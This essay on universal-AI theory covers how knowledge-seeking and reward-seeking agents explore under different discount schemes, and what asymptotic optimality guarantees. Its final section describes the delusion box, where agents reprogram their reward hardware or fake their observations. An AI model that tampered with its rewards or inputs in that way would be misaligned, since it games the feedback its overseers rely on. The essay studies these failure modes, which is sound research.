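Orseau and colleagues designed their knowledge-seeking agent for any countable model class and any prior, including the usual one. Leike and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* describe the agent as maximising the information it expects to receive by a finite step m, which may depend on the current step. This value is finite even if the prior's entropy is not, because each observation with n possible results carries at most log n of information. But this definition gives every plan a last step again, and the agent's behaviour depends on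 how m changes over time.

### When waiting is free

A finite total can still be a poor goal. If the agent cares only about what it will know in the limit, reading the dial now and reading it after a million steps are both worth exactly 3 bits.

The same argument applies whenever waiting a step leaves the world unchanged. The agent can still learn everything it could have learned by starting a step earlier, so waiting is always among the best actions. An agent that waits at every step never reduces the amount it could still learn, but it never learns anything. With a fixed lifetime, waiting eventually leaves the agent too little time to learn everything it could have learned.

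Waiting can even be strictly better than acting. Suppose a closed box contains a photographic plate that is slowly developing a picture of one of eight equally likely numbers. If the agent opens the box at step n, the number is legible with probability n/(n + 1), and otherwise the light destroys it. The expected information gain is

3 × n/(n + 1) bits

which is 1.5 bits at step 1, 2 bits at step 2, 2.73 bits at step 10 and 2.97 bits at step 100. The value can come as close to 3 bits as the agent likes, but no policy reaches 3 bits, because opening the box one step later is always better. Never opening it is worth nothing. Choosing the moment at random doesn't help, since an average of values below 3 is also below 3. The prior has only 3 bits of entropy, so a finite total does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

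Reward-seeking agents can have the same problem. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that must output zeros for a while before its ones earn anything. A run of s zeros lets it collect s² rewards, so with a lifetime of 110 steps it should output 10 zeros and then collect 100 rewards. If the lifetime is infinite, a longer run of zeros would always allow more reward, so the agent outputs zeros forever.

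### The long-run average

Reinforcement learning often handles endless tasks by maximising average reward per step. For an agent rewarded only for learning in a finite world, the long-run average is zero. The coin yields 0.027 bits per toss over the first 100 tosses and 0.000009 bits per toss over the first million. If the prior has finite entropy, the average over T steps is at most that entropy divided by T. An agent that explores everything therefore has the same long-run average as one that does nothing.

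The average is more useful if there is always something new to learn. If the agent can toss a new coin at every step, it can average 0.28 bits per step by always tossing, and it averages 0.14 if it tosses only at every second step. But a finite delay doesn't change the long-run average, even if the agent idles for the first million steps. The average may also never converge. If the agent alternates between tossing new coins and resting, in blocks that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on), its average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.19 bits per step.

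Letting the discount factor γ approach 1 does not avoid the problem with the average. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains that a discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ is a weighted average of the rewards, which should approach the ordinary average as γ approaches 1. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, proves a related result for very general discounts and environments. The average reward from the start and the discounted value from a late step onwards approach the same number if both have limits. For the single coin that number is zero, so the discount can distinguish between policies only if γ stays below 1.

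### Paying more for early gains

With a discount factor γ, a gain k steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as the same gain now. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the risk that the agent has to leave the environment before completing its plan, with probability 1 − γ at each step. The discounted value is the total undiscounted gain up to the time of leaving, averaged over the possible leaving times. For the coin with γ = 0.99, it is about 2.4 bits. The value is finite for every γ below 1, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

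Sun and colleagues prove that the discounted goal can be defined without a last step in their finite Markovian worlds. The discounted value of any policy converges as the agent looks further ahead (their Proposition 2), and so does the value of the best plan (Proposition 3). The limit for the best plan satisfies the same recursion the agent uses for a finite lifetime, and no policy has a higher value (Proposition 4).

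A simple bound shows why distant steps matter so little. With S possible next states, no step has an expected gain above log S, so everything more than τ steps ahead adds at most

γ^τ × log S / (1 − γ)

In the 60-state world with the corridor, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the total value of all information gained after the next 150 steps to less than 0.06 bits.

The bound depends on a fixed number of possible results. Sun and colleagues give an example where that number has no limit, an endless list of slot machines in which the nth has n possible outcomes. The agent starts with a Dirichlet prior worth one imaginary observation, spread evenly over the outcomes. By the formula for finite worlds, the first pull of a machine with many outcomes has an expected gain of about log n − 1 nats. At step t, only the first e^(e^(t²)) machines are available, so every finite plan has a finite value.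 But the largest available gain grows roughly as e^(t²), which eventually outgrows any discount.

Even with γ = 0.1, a single pull of the best machine has a discounted value of about 5 nats at step 2, 81 at step 3 and 8,900 at step 4. The agent should always wait, and the value of waiting has no upper bound.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the environment's total information content, or its growth rate, must be bounded. If the available gain grows by a factor r per step, a simple calculation shows that discounting keeps the total finite when γr is less than 1. The failure also requires ever larger observations, with a single result at step 4 carrying about 13 million bits. Leike assumes that there are finitely many possible observations, because an agent receives only a finite amount of information at each step. This assumption rules out the list of machines.

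Discounting also solves the problem of the box. With γ = 0.95 the agent opens it at step 4, for an expected gain of 2.4 bits, and with γ = 0.999 it opens it at step 31, for 2.9 bits. In each case, waiting longer would lose more through the discount than it would gain from a higher chance of a legible number.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows more generally that a best policy exists if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Expected information gain is bounded when there are finitely many possible observations, so the result also covers the pure learner, even if its prior has infinite entropy.

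They also state the result for weights with an infinite sum, provided the value still to come tends to zero under each policy. The box example shows that this condition is too weak. Without discounting, the value still to come is zero once the box is open and always zero if it is never opened, so the condition holds, yet no policy is best. The value still to come has to shrink at a common rate for all policies, and weights with a finite sum ensure this.

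### What a discounted learner is really paid for

If the agent can forget, discounting its information gains still rewards it for forgetting. Suppose it tosses the coin, erases the result, tosses again and so on, with γ = 0.9. Its discounted gains add up to 1.47 bits, although it never holds more than 0.28 bits. As with a fixed lifetime, the designer can reward the net change in retained information instead. Discounting prevents the intermediate values from cancelling completely, but what remains has a simple form:

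Σ γ^(t−1) × (R_t − R_(t−1)) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^(t−1) × R_t − R_0

Both sums run over every step t from 1 onwards. The identity comes from grouping the terms on the left side by R_t. Each R_t after R_0 appears twice, with weight γ^(t−1) at the end of step t and weight −γ^t at the start of step t + 1, and these weights add up to (1 − γ) × γ^(t−1). R_0, the information in memory at the start, appears only once. The term left over after a finite number of steps vanishes in the limit if γ^t × R_t tends to zero. A fixed memory satisfies this because R_t is bounded, and a complete record satisfies it if the number of possible observations is fixed, since R_t then grows at most in proportion to t.

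The weights (1 − γ) × γ^(t−1) sum to 1, so apart from the constant R_0, the agent is maximising a weighted average of the information it holds at each time. This is also the amount it expects to hold when it stops, if it stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. The agent that keeps erasing its toss scores 0.15 bits, while one that tosses once and remembers the result scores 0.28 bits.

The identity also connects two goals that differ for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Fasel and colleagues reward an agent at every step for how certain it is. If that certainty concerns Θ and rewards are discounted, their reward and the reward for net change differ only by a constant and a positive factor. The two therefore rank all policies identically, and both favour learning early.

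A high weighted average doesn't guarantee that the agent will know much at any particular late date. Suppose the dial is 100 steps from the coin and the agent can't return once it leaves. With γ = 0.95, the reading is worth 3 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.018 bits, when the agent sets out. Delaying the journey by one step loses 5% of that value, about 0.0009 bits, so the agent keeps tossing the coin until a toss yields less than this, after about 800 tosses. At step 500, it has 3.9 bits about the coin and none about the dial. An agent that aimed to know as much as possible at step 500 would toss 399 times, walk to the dial and read it, ending with 6.7 bits.

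With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves after a little over 60 tosses and has about 5.4 bits at step 500. It now leaves too early to do best at that step, whereas before it left too late. No single discount factor is best for every step.

With a fixed memory, the agent may choose knowledge it will later lose. Suppose it can read the dial only once, and can store either the full number, which vanishes after 100 steps, or 2 bits of it, which last forever. With γ = 0.95, the first 100 steps have more than 99% of the weight, so the agent prefers the full number, even though it will know nothing about the dial from step 101 onwards.

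### A horizon that moves with the agent

Practical programs often avoid infinite sums by planning a fixed number of steps ahead and replanning at every step. Because the horizon moves with each step, an agent whose only goal is information gain can postpone its best discovery forever.

In the earlier example of the hall with the coin, the door and the dial two steps away, an agent that always plans three steps ahead without discounting never reads the dial, even though every plan it makes ends with reading it. Its best plan at the start is still to toss the coin once and then go to the dial, for an expected 3.28 bits. After the toss, it plans again. Tossing first is now worth 3.20 bits in total and leaving at once is worth 3, so it tosses again. Even after a thousand tosses, another toss is worth about 0.0007 bits, whereas if the agent left at once, it would learn nothing in the third step.

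An agent that looks only two steps ahead can't fit in a toss before the dial, so it leaves immediately. Looking more than three steps ahead doesn't help either, because the agent then plans several tosses first and never finishes them.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with ordinary reward, where the amount the agent can collect rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and on towards 1 the longer it waits. An agent that looks two steps ahead always plans to collect at the next step and ends up with nothing. The developing plate has the same effect on a pure learner. Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely seem to have this problem, presumably because most strategic games don't reward waiting like this. Judging by the hall example, learners seem more prone to it, since a familiar coin always has some expected gain left.

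An agent is time-consistent if it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly which discount rules ensure this. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The rule is time-consistent in all environments if and only if, for every k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

In other words, the relative weights of any two future dates must never change.

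The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. It is also necessary. The sizes of an earlier and a later reward can be set so that the agent is indifferent between them. If the relative weights of the two dates then changed, a slight adjustment to one reward would make the agent prefer one reward at first and the other later.

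If the weights depend only on the delay t − k, only geometric discounting satisfies the condition, with each step of delay multiplying the weight by the same γ. Robert Strotz proved this in 1955 for continuous time, and *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) describes the corresponding failure of other discount functions in control theory. A moving horizon violates the condition because a date just beyond it has no weight until the agent takes another step, and then has full weight. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts this with a fixed lifetime, which is time-consistent because the last step does not move.

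Non-geometric discounting can also be consistent if the weights may depend on the agent's age. The table uses Leike's effective horizon, here the number of steps ahead needed to cover at least 90% of the remaining weight.

| Weight of a reward at step t, for an agent at step k | Time-consistent? | Effective horizon at step 100 | Effective horizon at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal until step 1,000, then zero | Yes | 811 | 451 |
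| Equal for the next 10 steps, then zero | No | 9 | 9 |
| 0.95^t | Yes | 45 | 45 |
| 1/t² | Yes | about 900 | about 4,500 |
| 1/(1 + t − k)² | No | 6 | 6 |

The weights 1/t² make an agent more patient over time. Their sum is finite, so a best policy exists under the same conditions as for geometric discounting. The identity for net changes still holds in a more general form, where the weight on R_t is the difference between successive weights. Late knowledge counts for more than under geometric discounting, but any particular late date still has a tiny weight.

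The last row of the table is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which economists use to explain why people change their minds. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulates the effect in a small world that the agent already knows. At each step, the agent could take 4 points, which returned it to the start of a six-step route, or continue along the route to 1,000 points. With one hyperbolic setting, it planned at every step to take the 4 points once more and then follow the route. It kept postponing the route for all 200 steps and collected 792 points, while the far-sighted policy collects 33,000. At the other hyperbolic settings tested, the agent kept to its plans, so hyperbolic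 discounting did not always cause procrastination. With geometric discounting, the agent showed no inconsistent actions, although with γ = 0.4 or less it was short-sighted and also collected 792 points.

### Keeping to a plan

A learner can still use a limited search if it discounts within that search. If the three-step agent in the hall has a discount factor of 0.95 and can't come back to the coin, putting off the dial by one step now loses 0.14 bits. The fourth toss is worth only 0.125 bits, so the agent goes through the door after three tosses, exactly when an agent with the same discount and no search limit would.

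Lattimore and Hutter prove a general bound on the value an agent loses by changing its plans. The loss is at most the sum of the changes in its discount weights from one step to the next, plus an error that can be made as small as desired by counting more steps. The agent therefore loses little value from rounding errors or from cutting off a geometric discount far enough ahead.

Alternatively, the agent can predict that it will change its mind. Lattimore and Hutter treat its future selves as players in a game, each choosing one action, and look for a policy that no single player would want to depart from. If the two-step agent with the box expects to open it at the next step, it should wait, and if it expects to wait at the next step, it should open it now. Two policies therefore qualify, one that opens the box at odd steps and one that opens it at even steps. The first gains an expected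 1.5 bits at step 1, and the second gains an expected 2 bits at step 2. Either is better than never opening the box, but the theory does not determine which the agent should follow. Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to prefer a time-consistent discount.

*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) points out that, to predict tomorrow's choice, the agent has to look as far as tomorrow's horizon, a day beyond today's. To predict the choice after that, it has to look another day ahead, and so on, until the horizon is far in the future and the agent no longer has the short planning problem that the moving horizon was meant to provide.

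An agent can also complete each plan before making another. Leike describes BayesExp, an agent by Lattimore that alternates between seeking information and collecting reward. When the information it could gain within its effective horizon exceeds a threshold, it follows the information-seeking policy for that whole horizon before checking again. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) presents an agent called Inq that explores by "expeditions", each maximising the expected information gain between its start and its end. If the three-step agent in the hall had to finish each plan it started, it would read the dial at step 3.

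## What will an agent that never stops learning come to know?

A geometric discount gives a pure learner a well-defined goal with no last step. Orseau and colleagues proved that, under this discount, their knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of even the actions it does not take. For example, even if the agent never opens a certain door again, it comes to predict accurately what would happen if it did.

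### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem requires a countable model class, meaning its members can be listed as a first environment, a second and so on. The list must include the true environment, μ, with nonzero prior probability. The horizon also matters, and the proof is shortest for an agent with a geometric discount and a prior with finite entropy.

Let ξ be the agent's overall prediction. For a plan π that covers the next m steps, let D_m(π) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from μ's probabilities for the next m observations to ξ's. The claim is that, for every m and with probability 1,

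max over π of D_m(π) → 0

as the agent's history grows. The maximum covers every plan open to the agent, including the ones it will never follow.

Let V_t be the discounted information that the agent expects to gain from step t onwards. A gain at step s counts fully in V_s, γ times in V_(s−1), γ² times in V_(s−2) and so on, so it adds less than 1/(1 − γ) times itself to the sum of all the V_t. The expected gains total at most H, the entropy of the prior, so the agent expects the V_t to sum to at most H/(1 − γ). This expectation is an average over the agent's whole model class. In the true environment μ, which has prior probability w(μ), the average is at most 1/w(μ) times as large. A sum of non-negative terms with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so V_t tends to zero.

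The agent follows its best plan, so no other plan is worth more than V_t. Discounting multiplies any gain within the next m steps by at least γ^(m−1), so the undiscounted expected gain of any m-step plan is at most V_t / γ^(m−1), which tends to zero as V_t does.

A plan's expected information gain is the average, over the environments the agent believes possible, of the divergence from each environment's predictions to ξ's. The true environment μ contributes its current probability w(μ | h_t) times its divergence D_m(π). This probability cannot tend to zero, because in the true environment the expected next value of 1/w(μ | h_t) never exceeds its present value, and a positive quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1. So D_m(π) must tend to zero for all plans at once.

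The usual prior over all computable environments has infinite entropy, so its entropy gives no finite bound on the total expected information gain. V_t still tends to zero if there are finitely many possible observations, because the environments that retain some probability in the agent's beliefs converge in their predictions about the results of its own actions.

The argument also holds only if the agent carries out its plans, since V_t would otherwise include gains the agent never collects. The agent in the hall that always looks three steps ahead without discounting is a counterexample. It keeps tossing the coin and never reads the dial, so its predictions about the dial never improve. This happens even if the model class is finite, with only 101 possible values for the coin's bias.

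The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will come to know Θ. With γ = 0.95, the agent with the developing plate opens the box at step 4, and one time in five the light destroys the number. When that happens, the agent never learns the number, but its predictions are still as good as the theorem requires, because the number can no longer affect the result of any action.

The proof gives little idea of how quickly the predictions improve. With 1,000 equally likely environments and γ = 0.95, the agent expects the V_t to sum to at most about 200 bits, but in the true environment the bound is 1,000 times that.

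### Learning along one's own path

A Bayesian agent that seeks reward gets a narrower guarantee with a much better rate. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, measure the error of a prediction by the largest difference between the predicted and the true probability of any event. For any fixed policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors of all its one-step predictions sum to at most

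ln(1/w(μ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)

With 1,000 equally likely environments and δ = 0.01, this is 16.1. The predictions can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 1,611 steps, however long the agent runs.

But this covers only the actions that the policy takes. For reward, Leike says this means that the agent learns the value of its own policy, while another policy may have a much higher value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* makes the same point about agents that use Solomonoff's prior, even though that prior is good for prediction.

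Suppose button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns a 5% probability to its giving 1. With γ = 0.9, pressing A forever is worth 6. Trying B once and then choosing the better button is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5.4, or 5.63, so a reward-seeking agent never tries B. It predicts every reward it receives perfectly. If B is the better button, the agent loses 0.4 at every step and never finds out. An information-seeking agent presses B first, because B has an expected information gain of 0.29 bits and A has none.

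Learning about every action takes much longer than learning to predict what happens along one path. If a safe has 1,000 possible codes, an agent that watches someone open it learns the code at once, while an agent that has to find the code itself needs about 500 attempts on average. Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this result for agents that seek reward. For a suitably chosen class of K environments, any algorithm may remain noticeably below the best achievable value for a number of steps proportional to K log K, whereas the bound for prediction depends on K only through log K.

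### Trying everything without end

A stronger result holds in the connected finite worlds of Sun and colleagues. Their planner's counts keep growing for every state–action pair, so by the law of large numbers its estimate of every transition probability approaches the true value.

To see why the counts keep growing, suppose the agent eventually stopped trying some state–action pairs. The expected gains of those pairs would stay constant, while the gains of all the pairs it kept trying would shrink towards zero. Some state the agent keeps returning to must have a neglected action, since otherwise the agent would keep trying every action in the states it revisits and would eventually reach the rest of the world.

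One of these recurring states has the highest value under the agent's plans. In that state, the agent learns almost nothing from a familiar action, which leads to another recurring state whose value is no higher and is discounted by a factor of γ. A neglected action must therefore be the best choice. The agent will take it on some later visit, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had given up on that action.

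The argument fails if the world has two unconnected parts, because the agent's estimates for the part it can't reach never improve. The theorem about untaken actions still holds, because it covers only plans now available to the agent, and none of them lead to that part. In a connected world, knowing what the agent's own actions could bring about amounts to knowing the whole world.

A one-way passage has a similar effect. The agent with γ = 0.95 leaves the coin for a distant dial after about 800 tosses and can't come back. If the coin is fair, the agent's typical error in the estimated bias stays at about 0.018, though it could have made the error arbitrarily small by continuing to toss.

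### Bursts of curiosity in agents that seek reward

A reward-seeking agent can use the same behaviour to avoid getting stuck on button A. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for such agents. Let V*(h_t) be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position in the true environment, and let V^π(h_t) be the expected discounted reward of the agent's own policy from there. Both are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

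- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps so far tends to zero.

An agent can meet the weak standard if it acts perfectly except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it tries an action that lowers its value. It does this only 20 times in its first million steps, so the effect on the average shrinks toward zero over time. It fails the strong standard because each new action of this kind lowers its value as much as the last.

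Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. A random agent has an advantage here because its probability of exploring can shrink to zero while it still explores infinitely often. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and that average grows without limit as the agent continues.

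Exploring at random moments isn't enough, though. Suppose an agent can learn something important only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it has a 29% chance of missing all of these opportunities. An agent that calculates expected information gain can use its model to predict when an opportunity is due.

BayesExp, the agent that alternates between seeking information and collecting reward, meets the weak standard. The threshold that triggers its exploration falls towards zero over time. A finite-entropy prior limits how much there is to learn, so exploratory phases become rarer. When the agent is not exploring, no plan within its effective horizon has an expected information gain above the threshold. The agent must therefore already predict the results of all such plans fairly well, so the plan it thinks best is close to the true best. BayesExp misses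 the strong standard because each exploratory phase lasts a whole horizon, during which the agent may collect almost no reward.

Lattimore and Hutter's 2014 paper gives a version of BayesExp for a finite class of K environments, with a non-asymptotic guarantee. It measures disagreement between predictions by total variation distance instead of information gain. The agent explores if following the best policy for some plausible environment would reveal a large enough disagreement. It keeps a running total of each environment's squared disagreements with the mixture, and discards any environment whose total gets too high. Every exploratory phase adds at least a fixed amount to some environment's total, so the number of phases is finite.

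The bound on the number of poor steps matches the lower bound except for one logarithmic factor, but its constants are large. With ten environments, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, it allows on the order of a hundred million steps on which the agent falls short by more than a tenth of the maximum value.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, the first agent proved to meet the strong standard in all computable environments. At each step it either takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward or takes the next action of an information-seeking expedition. It takes the action belonging to a particular m-step expedition with probability

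ρ = min(1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain of the expedition)

where η is a constant. The first limit keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. A one-step expedition gets at most 1/2, and a three-step expedition at most 1/36.

At every step, Inq decides afresh whether to continue an expedition that it might have begun earlier, so it completes a given three-step expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Committing to expeditions would make finishing them more likely, but an agent locked into long ones would repeatedly lose value, as BayesExp does.

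The proof again relies on the agent expecting to gain only a finite amount of information in total. From any moment, Inq completes an m-step expedition with probability ρ^m, and the expedition's expected gain is at least ρ/η. Each opportunity therefore adds at least ρ^(m+1)/η to what the agent expects to learn. The sum of these amounts is finite, so ρ tends to zero, and so does the information that any m-step plan could still provide. Inq then predicts the results of all such plans correctly and exploits that knowledge almost all the time.

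This guarantee requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. With weights such as 1/t², the agent looks further ahead as it ages, and its horizon may grow faster than its knowledge. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent can meet the strong standard in that case, but they leave the question open. Inq is also incomputable, as is any agent with this guarantee for all computable environments.

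They tested an approximation of Inq in grids with one dispenser, which gave a reward 75% of the time. Over 50 simulations in a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, a method that draws one environment from the posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. In a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling often drew an environment whose dispenser was too far away for its six-step planner and then moved at random, while the other two always had a reason to visit new squares. Exploring these grids well just means visiting new squares, so the tests provide little evidence about how Inq would do in the harder environments it was designed for.

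### Destroyed or incapacitated

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives zero reward from then on meets the strong standard, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this happens more generally. For any strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call an event accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a fixed sequence of behaviour would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to reach any such situation again.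 They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

An agent with this guarantee must try everything infinitely often. However often a dangerous action has turned out badly, some computable environment is consistent with the whole history and gives the maximum reward for taking that action next. An agent that never tried the action again would fail in that environment. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of being destroyed within 500 attempts is 99.3%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

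The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent in such a "heaven" could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that even without this assumption, the result holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. The usual way to avoid the problem is to assume that every mistake can be undone, as in the connected worlds of Sun and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues object that an agent designed on that assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false, because the agent ignores irreversible mistakes, which matter most.

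### Does a pure learner avoid traps?

The theorem concerns reward, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that values only information. Orseau and colleagues found that their agent avoids inescapable traps, which makes sense because a trap ends all further learning. But the agent has less reason to avoid traps as it runs out of other things to learn.

Suppose the agent has a lever as well as the coin of unknown bias. It thinks there is a 10% chance that pulling the lever ends all further learning, and that otherwise the lever does nothing. Pulling it would reveal which is true, for an expected gain of 0.47 bits. With γ = 0.95, delaying the pull by one step loses 5% of this, or 0.023 bits. But a toss counts for more before the pull than after it, when it would come a step later and happen only if learning had not ended. The toss after the pull counts 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, times as much,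 so tossing first saves 14.5% of the toss's value. This outweighs the loss from delaying the pull only if the toss has an expected gain above 0.16 bits. The agent therefore tosses the coin twice, for expected gains of 0.28 and 0.20 bits, and then pulls the lever.

This calculation counts what the agent learns from a fatal pull. If the designer counts the information only when the agent survives, the agent waits for about a dozen tosses but still pulls the lever. If it could toss a new coin at every step, gaining 0.28 bits each time, it would never pull the lever.

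Repeated danger is worse, because the learning theorem implies that the agent will keep taking the risk. Suppose each pull of the lever has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and the model class contains every computable environment. For any date at which the agent might stop pulling, the class contains an environment that matches the real one until then, but in which the lever does something new afterwards. An agent that stopped at that date would have the same history in both environments, so it would never learn the lever's new effect in the second one. The theorem guarantees learning in every environment in the class, so the agent can't stop by choice. It must keep pulling for as long as it can, and with probability 1 it ends up destroyed or out of reach of the lever.

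With the broadest model class, a pure learner can delay entering a trap but cannot avoid it forever. A narrower class can protect it. If the lever is fatal in every environment in the class, pulling it teaches the agent nothing, so the agent has a reason to stay away as long as anything else remains to be learned. This protection is only as reliable as the information the designer built into the class.

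### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a person who knows the environment. It calculates the expected information gain from exploration periods of various lengths. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Otherwise, it takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

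In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. Catt reports that, averaged over 20 runs in a 10-by-10 grid with traps, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into traps.

This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor never tries button B, Mentee may never discover that it gives more reward than button A. Exploration is also only as safe as the mentor. A pure learner that explored this way would lose the guarantee that it will learn to predict the results of every available action, because it might never gather evidence about actions the mentor avoids, but its curiosity would no longer drive it to pull the lever.

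### Worlds that keep changing

The results so far concern a fixed Θ. A changing world can still fit this description if the rule for how it changes is fixed and belongs to the model class. The agent then learns the rule but may not know the world's current state.

In a hypothetical vast hall of lamps, each lamp is on or off and switches with a probability of 1% at every step. An agent can look at one lamp per step. If it knows the rule for switching, it has nothing left to learn about Θ, but it can never finish if its goal is to know which lamps are on. It has 1 bit of knowledge about a lamp it has just seen, which falls to 0.92 bits after one step and 0.59 after nine, because the lamp may have switched.

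At any moment, at most one lamp can have been seen zero steps ago, at most one a single step ago, and so on. The information remaining from these looks adds up to about 20.6 bits, which is the most any agent can know at once about the current state of the hall, even with unlimited memory and time. An agent that looks at an unfamiliar lamp at every step gains 1 bit each time, so after a million steps it has gained a million bits, but it still has only about 20.6 bits of information about the hall's current state.

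In a changing world, information gain can again lead the agent to something worthless. A lamp that switches with probability one half at every step also gives 1 bit per look, but that knowledge is useless one step later. An agent rewarded for gains has no reason to prefer the slow lamps, but an agent rewarded at every step for what it currently knows does. A look at a fast lamp gives the second agent a total of 1 bit, while a look at a slow one gives it 20.6 bits if it doesn't look at that lamp again.

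### Worlds too large to store

An agent with a small memory can also keep gaining information forever in a world that never changes, because it can relearn what it has overwritten. For example, an agent with ten bits of storage can keep checking a million lamps that never switch and gain information indefinitely, though it never holds more than ten bits at a time.

The big world hypothesis is the claim that real environments are always far too large for any agent to model completely. Lewandowski and colleagues derive this limit from the agent's place in the world. The environment carries out the agent's computations, so the agent can only be a small part of it. Under their alternative goal, interactivity, the agent must keep adapting instead of converging on a final model. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as their capacity grew, while deep nonlinear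 networks struggled to sustain it.

Convergence is the wrong standard for an agent that never stops learning. If the agent can hold only ten bits, all the lamps matter equally and none of them ever switches, then storing the positions of ten lamps and never changing them is as good as any other rule. If the lamps do switch, the stored positions become less and less informative about the current ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore define the aim of continual learning as the highest long-run average reward that a limit on computation allows.

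The same approach works for a pure learner if its reward at each step is the information it retains about the current state of the world. With finitely many lamps and memory states, there are finitely many unchanging, non-random rules for choosing where to look and what to store. Each rule has a definite long-run average reward from a given starting point, so at least one is best. An agent that follows the best rule will know at least as much on average as it would under any other such rule with the same memory, and this guarantee does not depend on convergence.

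In the hall of slowly switching lamps, for example, a simple rule is to keep visiting the same ten lamps in turn and store each one's latest position. An elementary calculation shows that this retains 7.6 bits on average in ten bits of storage, if an external clock shows which lamp is next. Watching a single lamp forever would retain 1 bit. These figures measure how well an agent uses its memory, and an agent can score well while knowing almost nothing about its world. With a million lamps, 7.6 bits is less than a thousandth of one percent of what there is to know.

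## How would such an agent treat itself, other people and the world?

A pure learner's goal includes neither its own safety nor anyone else's welfare. It will protect itself, take things or spare people only if that helps it learn. It might not even need the world if it could satisfy its goal with made-up evidence.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility with an imaginary device, the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment. At every step, the agent can give the box a program that changes the next observation before the agent receives it. The box represents any shortcut an intelligent agent might find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

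Once an agent that seeks reward is confident enough that the box exists, it sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) is enough. For an agent that expects 0.5, this threshold is about 67%.

An agent with a goal recognises success by what it observes, and the box can supply those observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of success halves with each step of delay. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can display success in three, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough to tempt the agent. An agent that scores a point for each correct prediction uses the box to produce a sequence it already knows, so it no longer observes the real world.

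The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out environments with as much total prior probability as possible. Suppose there are 16 equally likely deterministic environments, four of which contain a delusion box, and the real one is among those four. If the agent uses the box to choose what it observes, those observations fit all four, so it can rule out at most the other 12 and gain 2 bits. Unaltered observations can also distinguish between the four, bringing the total gain to 4 bits.

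Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. For the knowledge seeker, they argue only that an agent that already knows how its environment responds will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

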